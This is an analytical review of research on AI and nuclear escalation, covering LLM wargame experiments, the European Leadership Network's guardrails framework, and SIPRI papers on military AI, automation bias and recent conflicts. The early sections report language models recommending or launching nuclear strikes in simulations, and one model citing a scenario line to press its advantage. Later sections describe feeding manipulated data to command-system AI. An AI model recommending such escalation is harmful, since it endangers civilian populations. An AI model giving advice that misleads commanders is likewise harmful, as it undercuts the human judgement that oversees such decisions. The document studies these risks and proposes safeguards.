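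Some results count games, which contain many decisions, while others count answers, which contain only one, and the researchers did not use identical settings. Even so, the results vary too widely for a single figure to meaningfully describe how readily GPT-5.2 uses nuclear weapons. Touchent's result is less alarming than it looks because the game rewards only winning, and launching always wins.

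Answers also vary within a single experiment. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once would not see this variation. But the most consistent model on these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

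The answers also varied by country. On average across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the state was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different doctrines, but nobody can tell how much without human answers to the same questions.

### Objectives, menus and repeated runs

Rivera and colleagues suggest that models escalate in these games because they learn from a literature more concerned with how conflicts escalate than with how they calm down. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of the game cause the escalation. They had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They avoided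 war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

League and Dawson played each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's games mattered. But some of Payne's material fits their explanation. One scenario included a line saying that the player's opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited it as a reason to press its advantage. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so part of the erratic style Payne attributes to Gemini may have come from the role.

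If the objectives are the cause, this would be only partly reassuring, because a defence ministry would give its model objectives too. League and Dawson propose a test that would take only a few hundred games, using the same model and scenario throughout and varying whether the game sets the goals and whether players choose from a menu.

A fixed list of answers can exclude what a cautious adviser would say. Jensen and colleagues' list had no option to ask for more information or consult an ally. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the replacement answers resembled an original option with conditions attached, so the list probably did not distort the results badly. But it left out those conditions, which can matter as much as the choice itself in a crisis.

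Running more games with one model would show only how that model, with whatever bias it has, behaves in that game, not how a different model or a person would behave. People are also an imperfect standard. League and Dawson point out that games push human players towards action more than real life does, and nobody in a simulation has to live with the consequences.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) use this sensitivity to reduce escalation. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, reduced the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes.

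Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that some of the earlier escalation was easy to reduce. But it covered only one model, with ten runs for each setting, and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that did nothing useful could have scored well. A control that depends on the wording of a prompt can also be used to increase escalation, since a staff that wants forceful options can ask for them.

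### From playing a leader to advising one

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. In Payne's games, as in those of Rivera and colleagues, a model's choice took effect at once. When a model acts as an adviser, its recommendation goes to a person, who may reject it, ask for another or never read it. The recommendation would be more dangerous if that person had automation bias and less dangerous if they distrusted the model.

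Jensen et al. and Touchent come closer to this situation because they ask for recommendations, but their experiments end before any person reacts, so they measure only part of the risk. A model that recommended nuclear threats in a fifth of cases might have no effect on an experienced commander, while a less aggressive model could do more harm if it left out a compromise the commander would otherwise have considered.

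Some games now pit people against models. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés faced a Russia played by AI over five turns, representing about a day of crisis. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia then judged how plausible its behaviour was. This is a sensible way to test a training opponent, but officers have every reason to distrust an opponent and may be less wary of an AI adviser.

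To measure the effect of advice, researchers would have to give the same crisis to comparable teams under four conditions: no adviser, a human adviser, a model, and a model told to look for ways out of the crisis. Such an experiment would need many participants. Lamparth and colleagues needed 214 specialists to fill 48 teams. Splitting that many teams among four conditions would leave twelve in each, enough to detect a large effect but probably not a modest one.

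## Several technologies at once: the European Leadership Network on compound escalation risk

Since 2020, the ELN has studied how several technologies could combine to escalate a crisis. Its central claim is that researchers who study AI, cyber operations, hypersonic missiles, space weapons and disinformation one at a time will miss dangers that arise only when these technologies interact. In a real crisis, for example, a government might face a blinded satellite, a hacked network and a forged speech within half an hour. Most experiments with language models don't test such conditions, because the information they present about the crisis is true.

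The project has produced a checklist that a government could use now. Its claim that the technologies' combined danger is greater than the sum of their separate dangers is plausible, but the project has not demonstrated it.

### From a literature review to a worst case

The project had four strands, and partners led much of the work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the literature. The Oracle Partnership, a forecasting firm, gathered data on technological trends from patents and product announcements. Two Washington organisations, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Arms Control Association, worked on methods for complex decisions and proposals for arms control.

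Roberts's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (2021) assessed the English-language literature available at the end of 2020. According to the Council on Geostrategy's *Emerging disruptive technologies*, he found that scholars disagree profoundly about how these technologies affect deterrence. The project therefore began with a weak basis for claims about six technologies, since there was no agreed account of what even one of them does.

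The first exercise took place on Zoom in January 2021. Former officials and other specialists imagined advising a nuclear-armed democracy under attack from a nuclear-armed autocracy (Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey, 2021, *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity*).

In one version, an unknown group causes a satellite collision, and its effects destroy much of the world's space capability. Both sides launch unproven drones to replace the lost sensors. The drones produce more information than people can sort, so the leaders rely on AI to sort it. Malware then corrupts the AI and cuts the links to the drones, which keep operating on their own. When the leaders try to talk to the enemy, they encounter several convincing versions of its leadership, created with deepfakes.

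This chain is the best illustration of the project's claim, because each failure makes the leaders depend on whatever fails next. A study of malware alone would not explain why they had come to need the AI. But the organisers designed a worst case, so everything failed in the most harmful order. The exercise shows that experienced people found the chain worth discussing, but not how likely it is.

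*New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control* (Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey, 2021) reports on a later workshop, held in March 2021, that drew 78 people on its first day. Participants saw hypersonic missiles as a problem more because nobody can tell whether one carries a nuclear warhead than because they arrive sooner than intercontinental missiles. They also wanted rivals to agree not to use cyber operations against nuclear command. All of them thought losing human control would be disastrous, but some doubted that people could keep up with the flow of information. *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (European Leadership Network, 2021) summarises a September workshop where younger specialists also worried that people might not know whether they were in the loop or out of it.

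### Five shared features and five decisions

The project's most careful analysis came from three researchers at Livermore. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, examine a conventional war that escalates between nuclear powers in the years 2025 to 2030. They write about a generic leader instead of a particular country, and justify this with five features that they expect to find in every major nuclear power:

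1. A national leader has to decide before anyone moves, brandishes or uses nuclear weapons, or delegates the authority to do so.
2. Leaders deliberate with others if they have time, and at least briefly if they have very little.
3. Information reaches them from many sources, including warning systems, intelligence services, commanders and advisers, and much of it passes through computers.
4. Nuclear operations depend at least partly on plans that the military prepared in advance.
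5. Leaders want forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate.

The second and third features matter most for compound risk, since an attacker could shorten deliberation and corrupt several sources at the same time. The list leaves out launch posture, which largely determines whether a false alarm can do irreversible harm.

Durkalec and colleagues then examine five decisions in order of intensity. For each, they ask how technologies might change what the leader knows, how much time the leader has, and how attractive each option looks. They consider six groups of technology: AI and data analysis, AI-enabled cyber operations, space systems and weapons, autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons, and quantum technology. They reasoned from published research and did not run games or collect their own data.

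| Decision | How a combination might favour escalation | How a combination might favour restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Send a nuclear signal | Drones, satellites and data analysis reveal targets the rival values, which a leader can then threaten | A cyber or anti-satellite demonstration replaces the nuclear signal |
| Use nuclear weapons first | AI surveillance, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks on defences make a limited strike look likely to work | Missile defences guided by AI convince the attacker that a small strike would fail |
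| Answer a limited strike | The same tools help nuclear missiles reach their targets | Cyber, space and conventional attacks offer a non-nuclear reply |
| Widen the nuclear attacks | A blinded rival mistakes a limited strike for an all-out one | Surviving sensors help leaders avoid a miscalculation |
| Launch an all-out attack | New sensors find submarines and mobile missiles | Better protection of those forces makes retaliation certain |

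Among other things, the researchers wanted to find out which combinations of technologies matter most, but they rank neither the technologies nor the combinations. They argue that the answer changes during a war. A leader with AI surveillance, hypersonic missiles with small warheads, anti-satellite weapons and cyber tools might be tempted to strike early, but the same set might allow a more limited reply once the rival has struck. Some cyber weapons work only once, and a network of sensors is useless if the software that interprets its data fails.

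Declining to rank is honest, but it does little to help a ministry decide what to fix first. A separate study at King's College London goes further by grouping technologies by their effects. According to the European Leadership Network's *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability*, one group shortens the time for decisions and includes hypersonic missiles, drone swarms and AI-powered cyber operations. King's College London's *Emerging technologies could risk catastrophic nuclear escalation* (2021) gives most prominence to a different group, the technologies that distort information and undermine trust.

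Durkalec and colleagues also conclude that cultural, political and military considerations will probably matter more than any of the technologies, which limits what readers can conclude from the rest of the project.

### How an intruder could reach the AI

Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, describe three kinds of cyberattack on a command system that uses AI. An intruder could steal information from it, shut it down when the staff depend on it, or feed it manipulated data so that it gives wrong advice. Bianco and Paul also mention malware that tampers with AI in hardware to remove real warnings or create false ones.

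Data manipulation is probably the hardest of these attacks to notice, because the software keeps working as designed. The intruder may only need to alter data at a ground station or in a database that the program uses, without breaking into the command centre.

An intrusion remains dangerous after it is detected because the victim still has to work out who is responsible and what they want. Durkalec and colleagues warn that hacking a rival's nuclear command and briefly blinding its satellites during a nuclear exercise could look like preparation for a nuclear attack. They also cite wargames in which observers had trouble connecting events in cyberspace with real-world stakes. A government could therefore overestimate or underestimate the significance of an intrusion.

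### Four problems in one warning period

The following case and its numbers are invented. Two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one of them has less than thirty minutes to assess a missile warning.

- **Minute 0.** Its satellite system reports five missile launches. There have been none. Someone has altered the data at a ground station.
- **Minute 3.** An AI program writes a summary for the commanders. It uses the satellite report and an intelligence database that has automatically copied the same report, and it concludes that two sources indicate an attack.
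- **Minute 8.** Security staff find an intruder in the network that carries data from the ground radars. They cannot tell whether it is the enemy, another country's spies or a criminal group, or what it has changed.
- **Minute 12.** The radars should now be able to see the missiles. They show nothing.
- **Minute 14.** A video spreads in which the enemy's leader announces a nuclear strike. It is a deepfake.

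Ordinarily, commanders could settle the matter by checking the radars, as NORAD did in 1979. After the intrusion, they cannot tell whether a clear radar screen means that the sky is empty or that the signal is blocked.

Suppose, for illustration, that in such a crisis one satellite alarm in 1,000 is real, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more likely it is in a real attack than in a false alarm. Working radars show nothing in 1 per cent of real attacks and 99 per cent of false alarms, so a blank reading divides the odds by 99, but it leaves them unchanged if an intruder may have silenced the radars. Suppose also that the commanders believe the summary and the video are each ten times more likely to appear in a real attack than in a false alarm.

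| Evidence the commanders have | Chance of a real attack, as they would reckon it |
|---|---|
| Satellite alarm | 1 in 1,000 |
| Alarm and silent radars that they trust | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Alarm and silent radars that they no longer trust | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with the summary counted as a second source | About 1 in 100 |
| The same, with the video counted as genuine | About 1 in 11 |

The corrupted satellite data starts the crisis, but the intrusion makes the other links worse. If the commanders still trusted the radars, the summary and the video together would bring their estimate only to about 1 in 1,000. This holds as long as working radars are better evidence than a summary or a video, which they should be. The intrusion also makes the video more persuasive, because the commanders are already asking who broke into the network and the video suggests an answer.

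Discovering the intrusion could also calm them. If they suspect that the intruder forged the satellite data too, they have little reason to trust the alarm. The intrusion raises the danger only if they find it easier to believe that someone is hiding an attack than that someone has invented one. It is easy to imagine them thinking this way in the middle of a war, but that is a guess about psychology.

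### The 2024 framework

In November 2023 the European Leadership Network brought ten experts together to list the risks that several technologies pose in combination. The German Federal Foreign Office, which paid for this phase of the project, hosted a second workshop in April 2024. The result was the network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024), which Bianco and Paul explain in their report.

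It covers AI, drones and other autonomous systems, anti-satellite weapons, cyber operations, deepfakes and quantum technologies. Bianco and Paul left out hypersonic missiles, which the Livermore study had included, because some ballistic missiles already fly as fast and experts dispute what the new ones add. Their omission is debatable, since participants in the March 2021 workshop had worried less about the missiles' speed than about uncertainty over whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

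| Class of risk | Risks | One of the guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-inherent | Malfunction, cyberattack, too little computing power | Look for weaknesses by attacking one's own systems |
| Operational | Automation bias and distrust, uncertain information and attribution, overreliance, poor training | Train operators to recognise signs of a breach |
| Strategic | Mistrust between states, leaders who do not understand the technology, hasty deployment, proliferation, private control, autonomy in nuclear command, loss of situational awareness | Pledge not to attack a rival's nuclear command |

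The framework contains 41 guardrails: assessments, training measures, good practices and public pledges. A state can adopt any of them without negotiating. Several are familiar, such as keeping launch decisions with people and holding fail-safe reviews. Under the more unusual ones, states would stop testing missiles that destroy satellites, because the debris endangers warning systems, and would attach digital signatures to all media they exchange through official channels.

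Each guardrail comes with one to three open questions. Bianco and Paul meant the guardrails mainly for discussion with the United States, Britain and France, and the questions for governments less willing to make commitments. This division is sensible because a ministry can answer a question in private without conceding anything to a rival.

However, the framework doesn't set a standard for satisfactory answers to its questions. Many begin with "how comprehensive" or "how effectively", so an official who wants to avoid trouble can just give a positive answer. The later Firebreaks project aims at more specific measures. A more surprising weakness is that the framework is about combined effects but mostly treats risks one at a time. Bianco and Paul link cyberattacks, AI and deepfakes when they explain why attribution is difficult, but no question directly addresses what happens if two safeguards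 fail together.

### Putting the questions to the invented case

The most useful question in this case is how robust the backup systems are. The satellites and radars were supposed to check each other, but one intruder could cast doubt on the radars by entering a single network. A separate line to the radar crews would be a cheap remedy. Commanders could ask the crews what the screens on site show, which would restore most of the radars' value as a check on the satellites.

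Another question is how the state protects information flowing through nuclear command. Digital signatures could show that someone had altered the data after it left the satellite, but they would not help if the intruder had stolen the signing key or fooled the sensor itself.

Another question in the framework is whether a state has measurable indicators of overreliance. A ministry could record how often staff open the original reports behind a claim in the AI summary. If they seldom do so in exercises, they are unlikely to do so three minutes into a warning. A February 2026 report presented on the European Leadership Network's project page supports this concern. In it, Ganna Pogrebna and Rishi Paul found that human judgement and AI systems can reinforce each other's biases.

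The framework's attribution question is how well a state's forensic work can establish where an attack came from and what it was for. In this case it could not do so in time, because investigators may need weeks and the commanders have about twenty minutes. A government that admitted this beforehand could write a rule for it, for example that an unexplained intrusion never counts as evidence of an attack. The framework does not include such a rule, but answering its attribution question leads to one.

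The guardrail on signed media would offer less protection than it seems to. A signature can prove that a statement is genuine, but a missing signature proves a video false only if the enemy signs everything it releases. A tested hotline would be more useful, provided both sides could confirm who was speaking, which is harder now that deepfakes can imitate voices as well as faces.

### Whether any government has used it

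No government appears to have said publicly that it has adopted the framework or answered its questions. Germany funded the work and hosted a workshop, but it has no nuclear weapons. The closest sign of interest from a nuclear power is a Biden administration speech at an event about the framework, published by the US State Department as *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*. In it, the United States committed to reducing nuclear risks in general and acknowledged opportunities and challenges in new technologies.

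The framework's design makes it easy for a state to work through the questions in secret. A state could have done so already, and the ELN may never learn whether its main product has had any effect. The ELN made recommendations to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, the P5 and NATO partly to get a more visible response, such as a joint statement or a working group.

The network has tried to test the framework in simulations. In October 2024 experts tried out two prototypes, one from the British software company Adarga and one from Charles Sturt University in Australia. Both use AI to simulate nuclear crises and evaluate whether the guardrails reduce the risk. The European Leadership Network's *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (2024) says the workshop supported the framework's measures, but does not compare results with and without them. In April 2025 the European Leadership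 Network (2025) still described the digital tool as a prototype it hoped to create.

### Can complexity make leaders more careful?

Leaders who know that any signal could be false may decide to wait. Durkalec and colleagues write that some combinations of technologies could encourage restraint, and that every hypothesis about disruptive effects "generates a counter-hypothesis". A leader who is no longer sure that orders will reach the missiles might, for instance, give up the idea of a limited strike. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2025 study of converging technologies also lists greater confidence in warnings as a possible benefit.

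Whether doubt leads to caution depends largely on a state's second-strike capability. In the invented case, a government with submarines safely at sea could ignore all four signals, while one that expected to lose its missiles within fifteen minutes would have a strong reason to act despite its doubts. The objection therefore holds for only some states, and it is a stronger argument for forces that can survive an attack than against guardrails.

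The second objection is that compound risk is hard to measure and claims about it are hard to refute. Six technologies can form 57 combinations of two or more, and examining each at five decision points gives 285 cases, even without accounting for differences between states. Someone who believes in compound risk could also explain any outcome, blaming complexity if a crisis ended badly and saying it had made everyone careful if the crisis ended well.

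The network's claim has also become stronger. In 2022, Durkalec and colleagues wrote that the effect of combining technologies differs from the sum of their individual effects, wording that allows for a smaller effect. In 2024, Bianco and Paul wrote that the combined effects are greater than the sum. They cite no measurement that would justify the stronger claim.

Surveys don't provide one either. For *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, researchers at the Hamburg peace institute IFSH asked 30 experts to score the likely effects of twelve technologies up to 2040. The average score was negative, and the researchers called the overlapping harms "negative multiplicity". But the experts scored each technology separately, so the study shows that many technologies may do similar damage but not that they make each other's effects worse. For *Emerging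 technology and nuclear security*, Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. They describe the expected net effect as ambiguous.

An experiment could at least test one combination. Researchers would give the same missile alarm to four sets of teams, adding a cyber intrusion for one set, a false video for another, both for a third and nothing for the fourth. Suppose the intrusion alone raised the share of teams recommending a higher alert by 10 percentage points, and so did the video alone. If both together raised it by 20 points, the two dangers would add up. If they raised it by 40, the network would be right that this pair compounds the risk, and if they raised it by only 5, complexity would have made the teams more careful. The ELN's published exercises presented the technologies together, so they cannot separate the effect of the combination from the effects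 of its parts.

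## SIPRI on military AI outside nuclear forces

Most studies by the two institutes examine the risks of AI within nuclear command, but a June 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examines how AI in conventional forces could affect a nuclear crisis. They argue that such AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no nuclear system used AI. Software that advises commanders could mislead them, and autonomous sensors and weapons could threaten an enemy's ability to retaliate. They relied on published work rather than collecting data, and describe the paper as a first step.

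### How a conventional attack can look nuclear

The argument depends on entanglement, which means that nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles, satellites or command links. American early-warning satellites, for instance, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. The United States also uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional strikes on ships. Russia's Iskander system launches short-range missiles that may carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

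When nuclear and conventional forces share the same systems, a government can misread an attack in two ways. An attacker may blind a satellite only to help its conventional missiles get through, but the victim also loses part of its warning of a nuclear attack and may think that was the purpose. A government may also see a missile coming and be unable to tell whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional.

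Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI could worsen this existing problem by persuading both sides that an attack on a shared system would work. They give the example of a sophisticated AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system, to which the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The attacker would have to be unaware of the system's nuclear role or indifferent to it, which is plausible in a war because states keep such roles secret.

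### Describing, predicting and recommending

Chernavskikh and Palayer divide decision-support systems by what they do. Descriptive systems organise data into a picture of the situation, predictive systems estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action.

All three kinds of program could contribute to the same mistake. Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one sees the other's dual-capable missile launchers leave their base. A descriptive program marks the launchers on a map as a nuclear-capable unit. A predictive program estimates that they will probably fire within six hours, and a prescriptive program ranks a conventional strike on them as the top option. The commander approves the strike, which destroys part of the rival's nuclear force. None of the programs belongs to a nuclear system, and the launchers may only have been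 moving to avoid an attack.

Prediction is the weakest step. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect AI to predict well when physics determines the outcome, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and poorly when it has to infer intentions from actions. That weakness matters in a nuclear crisis because deterrence depends on each side reading the other's intentions correctly.

They go too far when they write that AI, at least for now, "lacks the ability to exercise doubt", since some newer models decline to answer hard questions instead of guessing. But their point about intentions still holds, because a rival government may not yet have decided what it will do.

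### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it critically. It leads people to act on wrong outputs, as when an officer orders an alert because of a false warning. It also leads them to overlook things the machine did not report, so an officer may miss a real attack because the screen is clear.

Users usually develop the habit for good reasons. After a program has been right on many uneventful days, they come to see checking it as a waste of time. Overruling it also feels risky, because an officer who ignores a correct warning can expect more blame than one who follows a wrong one. Under pressure, the officer may not have time to check.

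Machine learning makes the bias worse because users cannot follow the system's reasoning well enough to challenge it. But Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that people may fail to assess an output even when they fully understand the system, because the decision is urgent or the data are too complex. Making models easier to explain would therefore solve only part of the problem. They also warn that a system that converses in ordinary language can seem more capable than it is, and that the layout or phrasing of its output can push a reader towards an escalatory conclusion even if the system recommends nothing.

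Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also warn that current AI could amplify people's cognitive blind spots and overwhelm decision makers with information in a crisis. As the amount of information grows, leaders have to rely more on a machine's summary of it.

Automation bias weakens human control even when people still make the decisions. A general who approves every order contributes nothing if each approval only repeats the software's advice. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest training users to challenge recommendations, checking information against several sources, and requiring several people to give authorisation at critical points before any nuclear use. The last measure would add little if those people had all relied on the same AI summary.

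The paper does not estimate how strong the bias would be. Players in several tabletop exercises distrusted AI advice, so some officers may make the opposite mistake. An army could find out which mistake is more common among its staff by planting errors in the software's output during exercises and counting how many the staff catch.

### Finding and destroying launchers

A counterforce strike on a mobile missile requires finding the launcher, tracking it and hitting it before it moves. AI can speed up the search through sensor data, and autonomy can help a weapon reach and recognise the target. If these tools worked well enough, both the attacker and the missile's owner would have more reason to strike first.

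Chernavskikh and Palayer expect small arsenals to become vulnerable first. They give no numbers, but a calculation, which is not SIPRI's, shows why size matters. Suppose an attacker has a probability of 0.9 of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The probability of destroying all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, for 10 launchers, and 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent, for 100.

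| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 11 per cent | Practically zero |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |

Better software that raised the attacker's success rate from 80 to 90 per cent would triple the danger to the small force and make no practical difference to the large one. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99 per cent to threaten 100 launchers as seriously as a 90 per cent rate threatens 10.

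At 90 per cent, the owner of ten launchers has a one in three chance of losing them all, which leaves the attacker with a two in three chance of facing nuclear retaliation. Few governments would accept that risk, though missile defences might stop a single surviving missile. The owner would therefore fear the technology well before the attacker had a sensible reason to strike.

The weakest assumption is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Launchers of one type have the same shape, use similar camouflage and receive orders over the same network. Software that has learned to recognise one may recognise them all, and an intruder in the network might locate them all. Shared features can also help the owner, since a decoy that fools the software once may fool it every time. In the extreme case, the attacker's method works against either every launcher or none. The owner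 then has a 90 per cent chance of losing the whole force and a 10 per cent chance of keeping all of it, whether it has 10 launchers or 100.

Both size and variety therefore protect an arsenal. Submarines, silos and trucks are hard to destroy for different reasons, so one breakthrough is unlikely to defeat them all. SIPRI's paper names India, North Korea and Pakistan as states with smaller and less diversified forces. Each probably has more than ten launchers, but an attacker may need to hit only a few places if the missiles have not yet left their bases.

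### Whether the major powers can still retaliate

Chernavskikh and Palayer accept an important limit to their argument. A disarming strike would take a great many weapons, however good the software, because it would have to destroy submarines, silo fields and several airbases. Citing a 2025 article by the political scientist Charles Glaser, *The end of MAD?*, they write that key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states are likely to survive in the near term. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

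This judgement is convincing for Russia and the United States. An attacker with a 95 per cent success rate would still expect to miss five launchers in every hundred. Earlier SIPRI research also found that better software would not overcome the main obstacles to finding submarines. The paper's summary is more alarming than this passage, warning that autonomy in counterforce systems may undermine strategic stability.

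But it answers only part of the case. It doesn't cover Pakistan or North Korea, and surviving missiles are useless to a government that can no longer send them orders. It also doesn't address misleading advice, which could cause a disaster between two states even if their missiles are safe. Governments may also refuse to believe it. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which China expects to become more autonomous. If so, China's missiles may remain safe because it builds more of them, which would preserve crisis stability but lead to an arms race.

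### Four conditions that change the risk

The same software could be much more dangerous in one crisis than in another. Chernavskikh and Palayer discuss several conditions that affect this, including the number of states involved and their alliances. Four of them apply to any pair of nuclear rivals:

- **Alert level.** A state that can launch within minutes has little time to discover an error. France has no launch-on-warning posture, and China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime.
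- **First-use doctrine.** A state that promises not to use nuclear weapons first, as China does, may be less inclined to escalate than Russia or the United States, which reserve the right to do so.
- **Authority.** One leader can order a nuclear strike in France, Russia and the United States. China may require a collective decision.
- **Distance.** Neighbours have less warning of a missile, but radioactive fallout from their own weapons could reach them, which is a reason for restraint.

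These conditions can conflict, and the paper does not rank them by importance. Storing warheads separately gives leaders more time, but it also leaves an attacker with fewer places to hit. A state that fears for its stored warheads might therefore move them to the launchers early in a crisis, and lose the extra time when its leaders most need it.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In April 2025 terrorists attacked civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India responded in May by striking what it said were terrorist bases in Pakistan. The fighting lasted only days but escalated quickly to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts.

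One target was the Nur Khan airbase, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, a political adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan had an interest in making the strike look reckless, but the figure is credible for the end of the flight. A BrahMos covers nearly a kilometre per second, so it flies the last 40 kilometres in about 45 seconds.

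The missile's speed and the short distance caused this shortage of time, not AI. AI would not have helped much. Software might have identified the missile faster, but the missile's track would not have revealed what was inside it. Pakistan's officers could find out only by waiting for the explosion. Distance was therefore the most dangerous of the four conditions, followed by Pakistan's refusal to rule out first use. The other two reduced the danger, because a collective body decides on nuclear use in Pakistan and nobody can launch a stored warhead in 45 seconds.

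The clearest role for AI was in false news. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a January paper for SIPRI, Wan (2026) describes AI-generated content that fed false stories of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. Mainstream media on both sides broadcast such stories. Wan cites India's chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, who said the armed forces spent 15 per cent of their time countering fake news.

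Wan thinks that this material could easily have led to a longer conflict, and possibly to a nuclear confrontation, but the evidence for that is thin. Wan does not say how many of the false stories needed AI, or report that anyone in either government believed one. A newsreader can falsely announce the capture of a city without AI. SIPRI itself warned in June 2025 that strikes on nuclear-related sites, together with disinformation from third parties, had "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". ThePrint quoted this warning under a considerably stronger headline, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*.

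Disinformation is also different from the two dangers that Chernavskikh and Palayer analyse. The conflict illustrates entanglement well, but neither SIPRI paper offers evidence that decision-support software or AI-guided counterforce shaped it.

### Ukrainian drones and Russian nuclear forces

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but it has damaged some of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 its drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. In June 2025, in Operation Spider Web, it used 117 drones to attack airfields across Russia. Wan reports that each drone cost at most a few thousand dollars and that together they did an estimated $7 billion in damage.

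The targets were long-range aircraft that had fired cruise missiles at Ukraine, so the attack had a conventional purpose. But Wan cites an estimate that 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons. Wan's earlier article, *Multi-domain escalation risk* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025), says the attack damaged more than 40 bombers. Both figures are uncertain. The lower one, which covers only nuclear-capable bombers, comes from an article published on the Russian site Pravda.ru the day after the attack.

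Wan writes that the drones were trained with AI. According to Ukraine's security service, people controlled them during the attack, and software flew a drone along a planned route if it lost its signal. AI therefore made the operation more resistant to jamming. Surprise probably mattered more, because Ukraine had smuggled the drones to the edge of the airfields in trucks, and the bombers were parked in the open. Chernavskikh and Palayer also describe the drones that struck Russia's warning radars as AI-enabled, but don't say what the AI did.

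Wan overstates the damage in concluding that the operation "effectively undermined" Russia's nuclear forces. The drones hit aircraft, but Russia keeps its high-alert warheads on ballistic missiles. So on 2 June Russia could retaliate against a nuclear attack almost as well as it could on 31 May, which fits Glaser's view of large and varied arsenals.

The strikes on radars are more worrying because they affect what Russia can detect. Three of the four conditions were also unfavourable, because Russia had missiles on high alert, a single leader with authority to use them, and a doctrine that allows first use. In November 2024 it had revised that doctrine to name uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could justify a nuclear response, and to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear power. Read literally, the new text could apply to Spider Web. Some Russian military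 bloggers demanded a nuclear response, but officials did not, and none followed.

That restraint is evidence against any simple claim that damaging nuclear forces leads to nuclear war. It may be partly because the attacker was Ukraine, which could not have followed the drones with a nuclear strike. The same attack by the United States would have looked much more like the start of a nuclear strike.

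### The Stockholm scenarios

On 22 and 23 September 2025 SIPRI brought diplomats and experts to Stockholm to discuss the questions Chernavskikh and Palayer had raised. The participants, who included people from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three scenarios to decide whether military AI creates new escalation risks or worsens old ones.

SIPRI announced a publication based on the workshop, but it does not appear to have come out, and SIPRI has not described the scenarios publicly. In October 2026 it held an event with Sweden's mission at the United Nations in New York, where speakers drew on what SIPRI (2026) calls "scenario-based analyses". They asked much the same questions as a year earlier, including which uses of AI matter most and whether the risks need new remedies.

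The published evidence favours the view that AI worsens old risks. Entanglement, counterforce and automation bias all predate machine learning. The best candidate for a new risk is convincing forgeries produced within minutes, but governments lied in wartime long before AI.

### Escalation across several domains

Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, treats AI as part of a wider problem in which modern military operations cross from land, sea and air into cyberspace, outer space and public information. For example, a cyberattack hit the Viasat satellite network as Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Like the ELN's researchers, Wan worries about technologies acting together, but pays more attention to the lack of shared rules.

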